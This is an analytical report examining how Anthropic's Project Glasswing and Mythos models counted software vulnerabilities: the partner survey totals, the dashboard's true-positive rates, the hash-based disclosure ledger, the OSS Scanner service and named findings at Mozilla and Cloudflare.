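Time alone could account for most of the growth. The May report came 45 days after the launch, and July ended 115 days after it. A group that found 10,000 serious flaws in the first 45 days and continued at the same pace, with no new partners and no improvement in the model, would have reached about 25,600 by the end of July, which is close to the lower estimate of 27,500.

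The May count may also have stopped before May 22, because Anthropic described it as the result "after one month". At 10,000 flaws every 30 days, the same group would have reached about 38,300 by the end of July. That is more than the survey found, and the likeliest reason for the shortfall would be that many partners did not answer.

A steady pace is only an assumption. The first scan of an old program can turn up mistakes that have accumulated for decades, and a second scan has fewer left to find. But partners may have needed weeks to work through the model's April findings. A flaw found in April and confirmed by an engineer in July would count toward the October total, and might also have been in the May figure. Anthropic says partners had also begun using the model to check new code before release, which gives it new mistakes to find.

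The 150 organizations that joined in June would have added to the count, but probably by less than you would expect from a group that size. They had at most 59 days before the end of July. Hospitals and water companies also write much less software than Microsoft or Google, although some of the vendors in the group may have had a lot of code to scan.

Partners had even less time with the newer model. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a technology website, dates their move from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 to June 9. The US government then ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Mythos 5. An October 2026 Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, says the suspension lasted from June 12 to July 1. If these dates are right, partners could use Mythos 5 for about five of the 16 weeks between the launch and the end of July. It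 could have raised the count in July, but partners must have done much of the work before that with Mythos Preview.

Better tools may have helped throughout. In May, Anthropic began offering qualifying customers the software that it and its partners had built around the model. It includes a program that maps a company's code, starts many copies of the model to scan different parts, sorts their findings and writes reports. Another tool identifies the parts of a system that an attacker would most likely target, so that the model examines those first. By June, partners that had been building their own tools in April could use that time for scanning instead.

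Finally, Anthropic changed how it collected the numbers, or at least how it described them. In May it summarized what partners had told it, without explaining how it had gathered the figures. In October it cited a survey. A survey may prompt a partner to search its records and report flaws it hadn't mentioned before, which would raise the total even if the partner had found nothing new since May.

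The number of flaws per partner would help to separate these causes, but Anthropic has not published who answered the survey. Fifty partners working for 45 days make 75 partner-months, so the May figure is about 133 serious flaws per partner per month. The table gives the same rate for the end of July under four assumptions about the survey. It uses 30,000 serious flaws, a round number within the range for partners alone, and assumes that every new partner started on June 2.

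| Who answered the survey | Partner-months by the end of July | Serious flaws per partner per month | Compared with May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all 200 partners | 487 | 62 | 0.5 times |
| The 50 original partners | 192 | 156 | 1.2 times |
| 40 original partners | 153 | 196 | 1.5 times |
| 10 original and 30 new partners | 97 | 308 | 2.3 times |

Partners could have found the same 30,000 flaws at half their earlier pace or at more than twice that pace. In the first row, new partners and extra time explain the whole rise, and any benefit from better models was outweighed by something else, such as newcomers having little code. In the last row, each partner found far more flaws than before. A better model or better tools would naturally explain that, but an unusually large software maker among the ten original partners would explain it equally well.

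The range is wider still because the end date of the May count is uncertain. If the count stopped after 30 days, the May rate was 200 per partner per month, and the third row would show almost no change instead of a 50% increase. A monthly count from the original 50 partners alone would remove most of these difficulties.

The only outside measurement of the partners' pace is based on publicly disclosed flaws. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared large US technology firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian firms that did not. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the others, and disclosed about 150 percent more high-impact vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that access raised the number of flaws companies found, if the Chinese and Russian firms are a fair guide to what the US firms would have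 disclosed without it.

The increase is much smaller than the more than tenfold rise in bug-finding that several partners reported to Anthropic in May. Those partners may have been the most successful ones, and public disclosures leave out flaws that are in private code or not yet patched. Some of the model's findings also replaced discoveries that other people would have made. Mosk found that outside researchers reported about half as many vulnerabilities in the code of firms with access. The study compares the periods before and after the launch, so it is evidence of a jump when partners received the model, but it cannot show whether they were finding flaws faster in July than in May.

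## Anthropic's own scan of open-source software, where the checking is documented

Anthropic's count of its own open-source findings is much smaller than the partners' count, but outsiders can follow it through each stage. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic's dashboard listed 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as real, a true positive rate of 94.2 percent. The 5,500 verified vulnerabilities announced in October appear to be an earlier count from the same series.

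### From candidate to ledger entry

In this scan, a finding counts as "confirmed" once one of the six outside firms judges it to be real, before the maintainer has seen it. The firm or Anthropic then checks whether a fix already exists before writing the report. Anthropic acknowledges that a firm may sometimes confirm a false finding or reject a real one.

By November 2, maintainers had received 1,862 of the 6,009 findings that had passed a firm's review, fewer than a third. Anthropic attributes the delay to limited capacity. Some of the rest may be repeats or flaws that no maintainer would fix, but the dashboard does not separate those from findings still waiting to be sent.

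Another 3,225 findings went to maintainers without this independent check, in many cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. By Anthropic's own numbers, these make up 63 percent of the 5,087 findings it had reported, although its disclosure policy states that every report "generally reflects a finding that a human security researcher has reviewed and confirmed".

Anthropic adds a finding to the disclosure ledger once it has reported the flaw or plans to, so an entry can appear before the maintainer knows about the flaw.

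### What a hash can prove

For the image library with the missing length check, for example, Anthropic writes a document that names the project, the version of the code and the faulty line, and describes the flaw and how to reproduce it. The document also includes the severity ratings from Claude and the firm, and a fingerprint of the file that triggers the crash. Anthropic runs the document through a public formula called SHA-3-512, which turns text of any length into a 128-character string. Changing "32 bytes" to "33 bytes" in the document would produce a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from the string, or to write a second document that produces the same string.

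Anthropic publishes the string and keeps the document private until the disclosure window closes. It then publishes the document, and anyone can run the formula on it and check the result against the string. If a researcher saved a copy of the ledger on September 1, and a description Anthropic publishes in December matches a hash in that copy, the description must have existed by September 1 and not changed since.

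The proof of the date is the saved copy, not the date printed beside the hash. Anthropic warns that its "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. This matters because Anthropic updates the ledger in batches, and Garrity counted only two batches by early September. A hash that first appeared in late August with a June date proves only that the finding existed by late August.

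A hash also doesn't show whether the flaw is real. Anthropic could hash a description of a nonexistent flaw, and the entry would look like any other. By November 2, the ledger had 419 withdrawn entries. Some were findings that Anthropic had retracted or that other people already knew about. Others may only reflect an edit, since any change to the document creates a new hash and a new entry.

The hashes stop Anthropic from quietly rewriting a weak finding as a strong one after a maintainer has objected. Anthropic's rules also forbid removing a hash, so findings that fail stay visible as withdrawn or duplicate entries.

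The ledger cannot confirm the larger totals. It had 7,349 entries in November, compared with 37,966 candidates, and it leaves out confirmed findings that Anthropic has no current plan to report. Outsiders have to rely on Anthropic and the firms it engaged for the figure of 6,009. For most entries, the public can see only a hash, some dates and perhaps a severity rating, although VulnCheck describes all 7,349 as "made public".

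Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), posted on November 16, announced the shorter disclosure windows described earlier, which should let outsiders check findings sooner from next year.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives 5,087 of the ledger's entries as disclosed, 217 as fixed, 419 as withdrawn and 1,654 as duplicates. These add up to 7,377, which is 28 more than the ledger contains. The 5,087 disclosed entries most likely include the 217 fixed ones, which would leave 189 that Anthropic had not yet reported. VulnCheck suspects a bug that inflates the number marked as disclosed.

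### The two samples of May 22

When Anthropic opened the dashboard on May 22, it listed 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities from a scan of more than 1,000 projects. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8 percent, according to the trade publication SecurityWeek.

The progress report that Anthropic published the same day used a different sample. It covered the 1,752 candidates that reviewers had assessed, out of the 6,202 that Claude had rated high or critical. Of the assessed candidates, 90.6 percent were real and 62.4 percent were both real and serious. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* prints the counts from both samples. Their true positive rates are so close that a reader could easily mistake them for one result.

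The samples must overlap heavily, which shows that the firms had mostly reviewed serious-looking candidates. If the 1,900 included all 1,752 serious-looking candidates that were assessed, then reviewers had checked 28 percent of the serious-looking candidates but only 148, or less than 1 percent, of the 16,817 that Claude rated medium or low. The true split is probably a little different, because Anthropic's own staff assessed a few of the 1,752 and the dashboard counts only reviews by outside firms.

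So the 90.8 percent was in practice a rate for serious-looking candidates. It gave very little information about the milder ones, which made up nearly three quarters of the total.

Anthropic applied the 62.4 percent rate only to the 6,202 candidates rated high or critical, and estimated that the scan had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. This is more careful than applying it to all 23,019 candidates, but it still assumes that the 4,450 unassessed candidates would be confirmed as serious at the same rate as the 1,752 that were assessed. If reviewers started with the clearest cases, the rate for the rest would be lower.

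### The count from May to November

| Date of the count | Candidates | Reviewed | Share reviewed | Confirmed as real | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 23,019 | 1,900 | 8% | 1,726 | 90.8% |
| August 26 | 26,153 | 5,008 | 19% | 4,576 | 91.4% |
| Early October | More than 29,000 | About 6,000 | About 20% | 5,500 | About 92% |
| November 2 | 37,966 | 6,376 | 17% | 6,009 | 94.2% |

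Garrity published the 26,153 in a September post, but the post's ledger totals match the August 26 snapshot, so the table uses the earlier date. The October row combines rounded numbers from two announcements. It may also cover a shorter period than the other rows, because Anthropic dated the 5,500 from April to October, while the November dashboard includes findings dating back to November 1, 2025, some of them by Claude models other than Mythos.

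Between May 22 and November 2, the firms reviewed about 27 candidates a day while Claude added about 91. On November 2, 31,590 candidates were still unreviewed. At the same pace, the firms would need more than three years to review them, even if Claude stopped scanning. In June, Garrity estimated in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that sending the May candidates to maintainers would take about 2.4 years at the speed of the first two months.

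The imbalance got much worse in October. Claude added nearly 9,000 candidates in about a month, compared with about 3,100 in the three months from late May to late August. The firms' total rose by only a few hundred, so the share of candidates that anyone had reviewed fell after growing since May.

VulnCheck asks how the true positive rate could reach 94.2 percent while Anthropic was withdrawing findings and marking many more as duplicates. This is partly because Anthropic counts a duplicate of a real flaw as a true positive. But that definition does not explain why the number of confirmed findings rose by 1,433 between August 26 and November 2, while the number of reviewed findings rose by only 1,368.

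The number of rejected findings fell from 432 to 367, so Anthropic or the firms must have changed the status of at least 65 older findings or removed them from the count. Without those changes, the rate would have reached only 93.2 percent even if all 1,368 new reviews had confirmed the findings. There may have been good reasons for the changes. A firm might have failed to trigger a flaw in the summer and succeeded in the fall with better instructions, or Anthropic might have merged duplicates of the same false alarm. Anthropic publishes a list of changes between its updates, but it doesn't include this one. The rise from 91.4 to 94.2 percent is therefore poor evidence that Claude's findings became more accurate.

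### What the true positive rate leaves in

Anthropic says it counts duplicates and flaws that nobody will fix as true positives because it relies on the firms for the count and only learns later what the maintainer thinks. It calls the number of true positives just one proxy for impact and considers the number of patches more reliable, though patches take longer to appear.

Before launching OSS Scanner, a free scanning service for open-source projects, Anthropic ran a small test in which penetration testers (specialists in breaking into systems with permission) examined 97 high and critical findings from 48 projects. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 85 met Anthropic's standard for reporting, 11 were genuine but repeated a known issue or another finding, and one was invalid. The dashboard's definition counts the repeats as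 true positives, which gives a rate of 96 out of 97, or 99 percent, although only 88 percent of the findings were both real and worth reporting.

If repeats were equally common among the 6,009 confirmed findings, about 690 would be repeats, leaving roughly 5,300 separate flaws. The test covered only 97 findings from an early version of a different service, so this estimate indicates the rough size of the problem but shouldn't be used to correct the count.

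A finding rated critical that turns out to be trivial still counts as a true positive, so the accuracy of severity ratings is a separate matter. The November dashboard compares Claude's severity ratings with the firms' for 1,868 findings. The ratings matched exactly in 88 percent of cases. The firms lowered Claude's rating 169 times and raised it 56 times.

Claude may well have become better at rating severity since May, but the May and November samples are too different to show by how much. Of the findings that Claude had rated high or critical and that proved to be real, reviewers kept 69 percent in those two categories in May and 96 percent in the November comparison. The November comparison covers only findings on the ledger, meaning those that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic reports serious flaws first. If a firm lowers a finding from high to low, that finding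 is less likely to get onto the ledger and be counted in the comparison.

Even in this favorable sample, Claude's top rating, "critical," was unreliable. The firms agreed with it in 170 of 302 cases (56 percent) and lowered most of the others to "high."

### Why three totals fell in November

On November 2, Anthropic lowered three totals: the number of findings reported to maintainers, the number maintainers had acknowledged, and the number Anthropic had sent directly without a firm's review. It did this mainly to remove duplicates, but it also stopped counting some findings it had withdrawn. The numbers of candidates and confirmed findings rose in the same update.

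Most of the duplicates seem to have been among the unreviewed reports. According to EconoTimes, maintainers who had asked for bulk submissions had received nearly 5,000 unverified reports by early October. The November dashboard lists 3,225, a drop of over 1,700. Over roughly the same period, the ledger gained about 1,650 duplicates and 174 withdrawn entries, together about enough to explain the drop. The number of findings reported after a firm's review did not fall.

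That pattern makes sense because a reviewer who has already confirmed the missing length check in the image library will probably recognize it when Claude reports it again from another part of the code. If Anthropic sends both reports straight to the maintainer, no reviewer has had a chance to catch the repeat. On these numbers, roughly a third of the unreviewed reports that maintainers received by October were repeats or findings that Anthropic later withdrew.

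It also helps explain why the correction did not lower the true positive rate, which never included findings that no firm had reviewed.

The "duplicate" label on the ledger means that a finding matched another of Anthropic's own. When Anthropic learns that outsiders already knew about a flaw, it may withdraw the entry or note the fact on the finding's page. The roughly 1,650 duplicates are therefore evidence that Claude found the same flaws more than once and that Anthropic was slow to notice. VulnCheck instead thinks their growth bears out a warning from September that the longer findings sit, the likelier it is that someone else will find and fix the flaws first. That risk is real, since Garrity had found 18 flaws on the ledger that maintainers patched before Anthropic reported them, but the duplicates are not evidence of it.

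### The figure of 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects

On November 30, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported that Anthropic had identified 5,087 vulnerabilities across 680 open-source projects. This looks like a later count, but it comes from the November 2 dashboard. (The 18,000 issues in the headline were in Anthropic's internal systems and belong to neither the open-source count nor the partners'.)

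Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers after removing duplicates. This figure is easy to confuse with October's 5,500 verified vulnerabilities and November's 6,009 confirmed findings because they are similar in size, but only 1,862 of the 5,087 had gone through a firm's review. The other 3,225 are candidates that Anthropic reported without that review, and some are probably false alarms.

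On its dashboard, Anthropic adds to the confusion by calling these findings "vulnerabilities" that it has "disclosed", which could suggest that somebody has confirmed them and that the public can read about them. Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, pointed out on a security mailing list in May that "disclosed" meant reported to the maintainers. At that time, Anthropic's total was 1,596 findings in 281 projects. Reviewers had confirmed 467 of them, and Anthropic had sent the other 1,129 to maintainers unchecked. Claude had rated only 175 of the unchecked findings high or critical, so the maintainers who asked for everything were getting mostly minor ones.

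### How far the rate applies to the unreviewed candidates

If the 94.2 percent rate held for every candidate on the November dashboard, Claude would have found about 35,800 real bugs in open-source software. If only half of the unreviewed candidates were real, the number would be about 21,800. The firms' reviews cannot show which figure is closer to the truth, because the reviewed candidates were not a random sample.

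The best documented difference is that more severe findings got priority. In the November comparison of ratings, Claude had rated 77 percent of the findings high or critical, against 27 percent of all candidates in May. This could bias the rate in either direction. A claim that a stranger can take over a server requires more things to be true than a claim that a program crashes on a damaged file, so serious-looking candidates could be wrong more often. But Claude may do more work on a flaw that looks dangerous, such as building a demonstration, which would weed out mistakes. Judging by the 148 or so milder candidates from May, the rate for milder flaws may be just as high, but that sample was too small to be sure of this and probably not typical.

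The false-positive rate also varies by programming language. Cloudflare, a Glasswing partner that handles a large part of the internet's traffic, found that many of the model's findings were false positives and needed human review. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that the problem was worst in C and C++, older languages in which a program can write past the end of its memory. The dashboard includes many projects in those languages. If the firms reviewed candidates in one language faster than in another, the rate for the reviewed candidates would not hold for the rest.

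Anthropic could resolve much of this by drawing 400 candidates at random from the 31,590 that nobody has reviewed and sending them to the firms. At the firms' average pace since May, the review would take about two weeks, and it would estimate the share that are real flaws to within about five percentage points. It would be even more useful if the firms also recorded how many of the 400 were new.

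### OSS Scanner sends the checking to maintainers

On October 8, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which sends reports from its strongest models directly to projects that sign up, without human review. Anthropic explained that human validation remained its bottleneck and that models had improved quickly. On CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, the success rate of language models had risen from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026.

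Only a project's core maintainers can apply. *OSS Scanner* says Anthropic accepts established projects that matter to infrastructure and users' security, based on factors such as how many others depend on the project and whether it handles data from strangers. The service is meant for teams that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. These teams get a first scan with a bundle of reports, then further scans for new flaws and ones Claude missed earlier. They can pause the reports or leave the service.

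Maintainers can also tell Claude in advance which inputs an attacker might control and how the project rates severity. This addresses a weakness in the main scan, where Claude rates flaws without knowing the project's own rules. For example, a maintainer who considers configuration files trustworthy could avoid reports about flaws that depend on someone tampering with them.

Pogorelec notes that the unreviewed reports carry no mandatory 90-day deadline. A deadline may start only if Anthropic later confirms the flaw through its normal process and notifies the maintainers. This is fair to volunteers, who would otherwise have to rush to deal with unconfirmed flaws before they were published. But a real flaw can then sit in a maintainer's inbox indefinitely without anyone outside learning of it.

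Opinions on the reports vary by project. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Pogorelec that AI reports from about 18 months earlier had been "appalling", but that Anthropic's, including raw model output, were as good as those written by people and sometimes better. He especially valued reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can verify them right away. Curl's developers rejected more than half of the scanner's reports that they published. Both projects are old and carefully examined, so a maintainer deciding whether to sign up can't predict from a project's maturity alone how good the reports will be.

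The service makes it more important for dashboard readers to separate the totals. A report sent straight to a maintainer can add to the number of candidates and reported findings, but not to the number confirmed by a firm. If OSS Scanner grows quickly, the number of reported findings could double in a few months while the number verified by an outside reviewer hardly changes.

### What the open-source scan suggests about the partners' survey

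The open-source results make it plausible that partners could find many real flaws. In several thousand reviews, outside specialists confirmed more than nine in ten findings. They were unfamiliar with the code and had no product of their own to defend. If the partners' engineers checked their own findings with similar care, few of the 129,000 should be false alarms.

The 94.2 percent true positive rate is the share of findings that are confirmed when checked, so it applies to findings that nobody has checked yet. Anthropic describes the 129,000 as already verified. If that is accurate, the partners have removed the false alarms they found, and multiplying the total by 94.2 percent to get about 121,500 would mistakenly remove flaws that passed the check. If some partners reported raw output from the model instead, the total needs a discount, but nobody has measured how large it should be for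 their code.

A bank's scan of its own payment system differs from the open-source scan in almost every respect that affects the rate. The bank's engineers know which parts of the system a stranger can reach, so they may dismiss a flaw that an outside firm would confirm and Anthropic would count. They may use other languages, in which Claude raises fewer false alarms. They also look at less severe findings, which Anthropic's reviewers have mostly left for later. Finally, they answer to managers who may want a long list to justify a budget or a short one to avoid embarrassment.

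The duplicates are probably a better guide to the survey than the 94.2 percent figure. Most of the duplicates on Anthropic's ledger seem to have come from findings that no firm had reviewed, so the risk of duplicates in the survey depends on how many partners let the model check the findings.

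## Firefox, Cloudflare and other named software in which the flaws were found

Anthropic does not appear to have published a breakdown of the 129,000 vulnerabilities by partner or type of software. The Hacker News quotes the October totals without one. Anthropic's earlier updates name only a few companies, and flaw counts are given for just two of them. Mozilla had 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, and Cloudflare had about 2,000 in the systems that carry its customers' internet traffic. Even if the total includes all of these, they make up less than 2 percent of it. The two results are still useful because both companies gave some account of how they looked for flaws and what they did with them.

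### Mozilla's 271 flaws in Firefox

In February, Mozilla's developers began using the newest AI models to look for flaws in Firefox. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) quotes a Mozilla post in which they describe scanning the browser with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, and fixing 22 "security-sensitive bugs" in Firefox 148. They then tried an early version of Mythos Preview. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities found in that first trial.

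Mozilla counted flaws that its own developers had repaired. This is a stricter test than the one in Anthropic's open-source scan, where an outside firm can confirm a flaw that nobody ever fixes. Mozilla's developers, who know Firefox best, judged each of the 271 flaws worth fixing. They would probably also have noticed a duplicate report about code they had just repaired.

A repaired flaw may not have been dangerous by itself. A browser runs each website's code inside a sandbox, a closed-off area that keeps the code from reaching the user's files. An attacker usually needs one flaw to take control inside the sandbox and another to get out. Mozilla's 271 flaws included ways out of the sandbox and weaknesses in backup defenses. These are worth fixing but may be of no use to an attacker who doesn't have another flaw to combine them with.

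Mozilla credited only three CVEs to Claude by name, so a search of the public catalogue for the model's work on Firefox 150 would have found about 1 percent of the flaws Mozilla counted. Much of the gap probably arises because Mozilla often groups many memory bugs found by its own developers under one shared CVE.

It is doubtful that the 129,000 include Mozilla's 271 flaws. In its May report, Anthropic listed Mozilla's result under "external testers", separately from the results of Anthropic's partners. The survey period also began in April, and Mozilla must have found many of the flaws before then, or very soon after, to have fixes ready for an April release. If Mozilla answered the survey, it could reasonably have reported all 271, only those it found from April on, or none.

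Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, called the browser's defects "finite" and thought defenders could now find them all, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. If Holley is right, the 271 bugs were mostly an old backlog. Other partners with old code would then also have reported their largest numbers in the first months, the period the survey covered.

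### Cloudflare's 2,000 bugs

Cloudflare ran Mythos Preview on more than 50 internal and open-source code repositories (Tarre, 2026, *Anthropic model can chain bugs into exploits, Cloudflare*). They included code that runs customers' programs, handles traffic passing through the network, implements internet protocols, and manages the network itself. In May, Anthropic reported that Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. That works out to an average of at most 40 bugs per repository, and the 400 serious ones were twice the average for a partner at the time.

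The count therefore includes flaws in both internal and open-source code. Anthropic or another partner could also have found some of the flaws in the open-source repositories, but probably not those in the internal ones.

To look for bugs, Cloudflare built a harness, a program that gives many copies of the model small, specific tasks and passes the results from one to the next. OraCore's *Project Glasswing shows Mythos can chain bugs* describes how a second copy, with different instructions, tries to reject each weak finding before a person sees it. The harness also checks separately whether the code is faulty and whether an attacker could reach the fault.

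In the example of the image library with the missing length check, one copy of the model reports that an overlong title overwrites memory, and a second checks the report and finds nothing wrong with it. Another then checks where the images come from. If Cloudflare's own staff make every image the program opens, the mistake is real but no outsider can use it. Cloudflare might still record it as a bug, so its total of 2,000 may include mistakes that do not fit the usual definition of a vulnerability. Anthropic used "bugs" for Cloudflare's total and "vulnerabilities" for the partners' total in the same paragraph, but may have meant the same thing by both. If it did not, Cloudflare could have reported anywhere from 400 to 2,000 of these findings in the October survey, depending on how it read the question.

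The harness explains how a company could check so many findings in a few weeks, but it also means that a model did part of the checking. A second copy of a model can catch the first copy's occasional mistakes, but both may be wrong in the same way, for example about what a rarely used function does. In May, Anthropic reported Cloudflare's favorable view of the false positive rate but did not give the rate.

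Cloudflare found that Mythos Preview could combine low-severity bugs, which would normally sit in a backlog, into one serious exploit. This makes it harder to count flaws by severity. Suppose one bug reveals a secret number, and another lets anyone who knows the number change a setting. Each is minor alone, but together they let a stranger change the setting. A company could reasonably record two low-severity flaws, raise both to high, or add the combination as a third finding. The partners may have used all three methods in arriving at their count of about 33,000 serious vulnerabilities.

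Cloudflare's result makes the October total easier to believe. If the company had kept up its May pace, it would have found about 5,100 bugs by the end of July, and about 25 partners with similar results would account for all 129,000. Cloudflare is a software company with a lot of code and a skilled security team, so a hospital or a bank might find far fewer bugs, while Microsoft or Google could find many more.

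### Palo Alto Networks, Microsoft and Oracle

The other companies that Anthropic named in May did not come with a number of flaws.

| Company | What Anthropic reported in May | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | 271 vulnerabilities found and fixed in Firefox 150 | Repaired flaws |
| Cloudflare | 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical | Flaws, including some that may be harmless |
| Palo Alto Networks | Over five times as many patches as usual in its latest release | Patches, compared with an unstated norm |
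| Microsoft | The number of new patches will "continue trending larger for some time" | A forecast of patches |
| Oracle | Finding and fixing vulnerabilities multiple times faster than before | Speed |

The number of patches can differ from the number of flaws. If three programs at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contain the same faulty code, the company may need three patches for one flaw. It may also fix ten flaws in one patch. Five times as many patches as usual could therefore mean much less or much more than five times as many flaws, and even the number of patches can't be calculated without knowing the usual number.

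Oracle's claim is even less precise. Working three times faster could mean repairing a flaw in 20 days instead of 60, or finding three times as many flaws each month. Only finding more flaws would add to the total.

Anthropic also did not attribute all of this work to Mythos. It cited the three companies as examples of patched software reaching users faster, and all three already had security teams and other scanning tools. Their results are consistent with a large increase in discovered flaws but cannot confirm any particular number.

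Some of the partners' benefits do not belong in a count of vulnerabilities. Anthropic reported that the model helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million wire transfer after an attacker broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. As far as the report shows, the attacker did not exploit any flaw in the bank's software.

### Four flaws and what an attacker could do with them

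The best-known flaws from the project are in open-source software. Anthropic found them itself, three of them before the project launched on April 7, so they are not part of the partners' 129,000. These flaws show how much the consequences can differ from one vulnerability to another.

The remote crash in OpenBSD matters because, as Anthropic points out, the operating system runs firewalls. Firewalls control which traffic enters a network, and crashing one could cut off everyone behind it. As Anthropic describes the flaw, it would not by itself have let an attacker read or change any data, but an outage alone can harm a hospital or a power company.

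Many other programs use FFmpeg to read and write video. Anthropic's launch announcement emphasizes how long the FFmpeg flaw went unnoticed but does not state what an attacker could have done with it. Flaws in video code often matter because the program has to open files from strangers, and a deliberately corrupted file may crash it or, in the worst case, let an attacker run commands. The flaw's age and the difficulty of finding it reflect well on the model, but they do not show how urgently the owner of a video app needs to fix it.

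Mythos Preview combined several flaws in the Linux kernel so that someone with an ordinary account on a machine could take complete control of it. The kernel is the central part of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. An attacker would first have needed a way to run programs on the machine, so the danger was greatest where many people share one server, or where a break-in had already given the attacker a limited account. A list of vulnerabilities would have a separate entry for each flaw, even though Mythos Preview combined them into one attack.

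Billions of devices use the cryptography library wolfSSL to set up secure connections. A flaw in it, CVE-2026-5194, let an attacker forge certificates, the digital documents that websites present to prove their identity. A fake bank website could have looked genuine and passed the security check, and a customer could have typed a password into it.

Maintainers have patched all four. In a plain total, the wolfSSL flaw counts the same as a bug that crashes a little-used program when someone opens a damaged file. Severity ratings reflect part of the difference, but not how many people depend on the software.

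### Power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware

The organizations that joined in June brought other kinds of software into the program. RTTNews names six of them: Okta, which manages employees' logins for other companies; the electronics maker Samsung; the memory-chip maker SK Hynix; the phone company SK Telecom; the military alliance NATO; and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) attributes the news about NATO and ENISA to the Financial Times. Anthropic said the group covered power, water and health care, but none of the six is a power company, a water company or a hospital.

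Anthropic's June announcement, made before the new organizations had begun, gives no findings by sector, and neither do the October figures as reported. The 129,000 could therefore include thousands of flaws in power and water systems or almost none.

There are reasons to expect a fairly small share. A water company depends on ordinary office software and on operational technology, the computers that open valves and run pumps. It usually buys these computers from a manufacturer and may not have the source code. If the manufacturer scanned the code and found one flaw that affects hundreds of water companies, the total would rise by only one, even though that flaw might matter more than a thousand flaws in an internal reporting tool. An agency such as ENISA, which mainly advises and coordinates, probably has little software of its own to scan.

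On October 8, Anthropic started a separate program for these systems, the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program. It provides models, research on attackers, and on-site engineers. Anthropic wrote that defenders of critical infrastructure had been severely short of resources. Its decision to send engineers suggests that it did not expect access to a model to be enough.

Findings from smaller operators are even less likely to be in the count. Todd reports that the Defense Access tier announced in October is open to infrastructure operators of any size, including regional hospitals and municipal utilities. Anything they find through it will come after the survey period.

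### Anthropic's 18,000 internal issues

In late November, EconoTimes reported that Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The launch announcement lists Anthropic among the organizations that Project Glasswing "brings together", so the company may have counted itself as a partner and included these issues in the 129,000, in which case they would be 14 percent of the total.

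It is very unlikely that Anthropic surveyed itself and added 18,000 internal flaws to the partners' total. Its May report distinguished the company from its partners, and in October it gave its own open-source findings separately from the partners' survey. If Anthropic had included its internal flaws, it would have had to say so for its description to be honest.

The units also differ. A "security issue" in a company's internal systems might be a flaw in a program, but it might also be an employee account with too many permissions, a password left in a file, or a server that nobody had updated. The last three are not new software flaws. EconoTimes does not report which of the issues Claude found or when Anthropic fixed them, so some of the work may have taken place after July.

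If the total did include the 18,000, the other partners would have found about 111,000, and the general picture would hardly change. One fairly young company found more than 18,000 things to fix in its own systems. Even if only a quarter of them were software flaws, that would be about 4,500, more than the average of 3,225 per partner if 40 partners answered the survey.

### The model and the effort behind it

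Partners received a new model in April, but they also received money, tools and a reason to search harder. Any of these could have raised the number of flaws they found.

The model may not be the only reason Mozilla's count rose from 22 to 271 within a few releases. Mozilla's team had weeks of additional practice, and it described a custom harness, with tools and automatic tests, as central to its results. The two scans may also have covered different amounts of code.

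To separate these causes, Mozilla would have to rerun the older model, Opus 4.6, on the same code as the newer one, with the same harness and budget. If Opus 4.6 then found, hypothetically, 120 flaws, the rise from 22 to 120 would be due to better tools and greater effort, and the rise from 120 to 271 would be due to the newer model.

Cloudflare came closest to such a test. It tried other leading models in its harness, and they found quite a few of the same bugs and sometimes reasoned about them better than the company had expected. They fell short at combining bugs into a working attack. Typically, a model would describe an interesting bug, explain why it mattered, and stop before showing whether anyone could exploit it. Cloudflare did not say what percentage of the bugs the other models also found, but its account suggests that the new model stood out more for exploiting bugs than for finding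 them.

Mozilla also wrote that it had seen no bugs "that couldn’t have been found by an elite human researcher". The gain was therefore in speed and quantity, which matters because very few such researchers exist and none could have found 271 flaws in a few weeks. Speed and quantity also depend on how much computing time and staff a company is willing to pay for.

Anthropic promised partners up to $100 million in credits for computing time and set a later price of $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that the model reads. At that price, the credits would cover reading 4 trillion tokens, enough to read a million-line program 400,000 times if each line is about ten tokens. Real scans use up the credits much faster, because the text a model writes costs five times as much and it may have to run many tests. Still, few security teams had ever had such a large budget for finding flaws.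 If partners had spent all of the credits and found only the 129,000 flaws in the survey, each verified flaw would have cost about $775 in credits, not counting salaries.

Mosk's comparison of technology companies with and without early access cannot separate the causes either, because the companies with access got the model, the credits and their managers' attention at about the same time.

Other tests point to a jump in the ability to exploit flaws. In May, Anthropic cited a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. The model also scored highest on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two academic tests of writing exploits, though Anthropic had supported the development of both. The institute later judged OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to be at a similar level.

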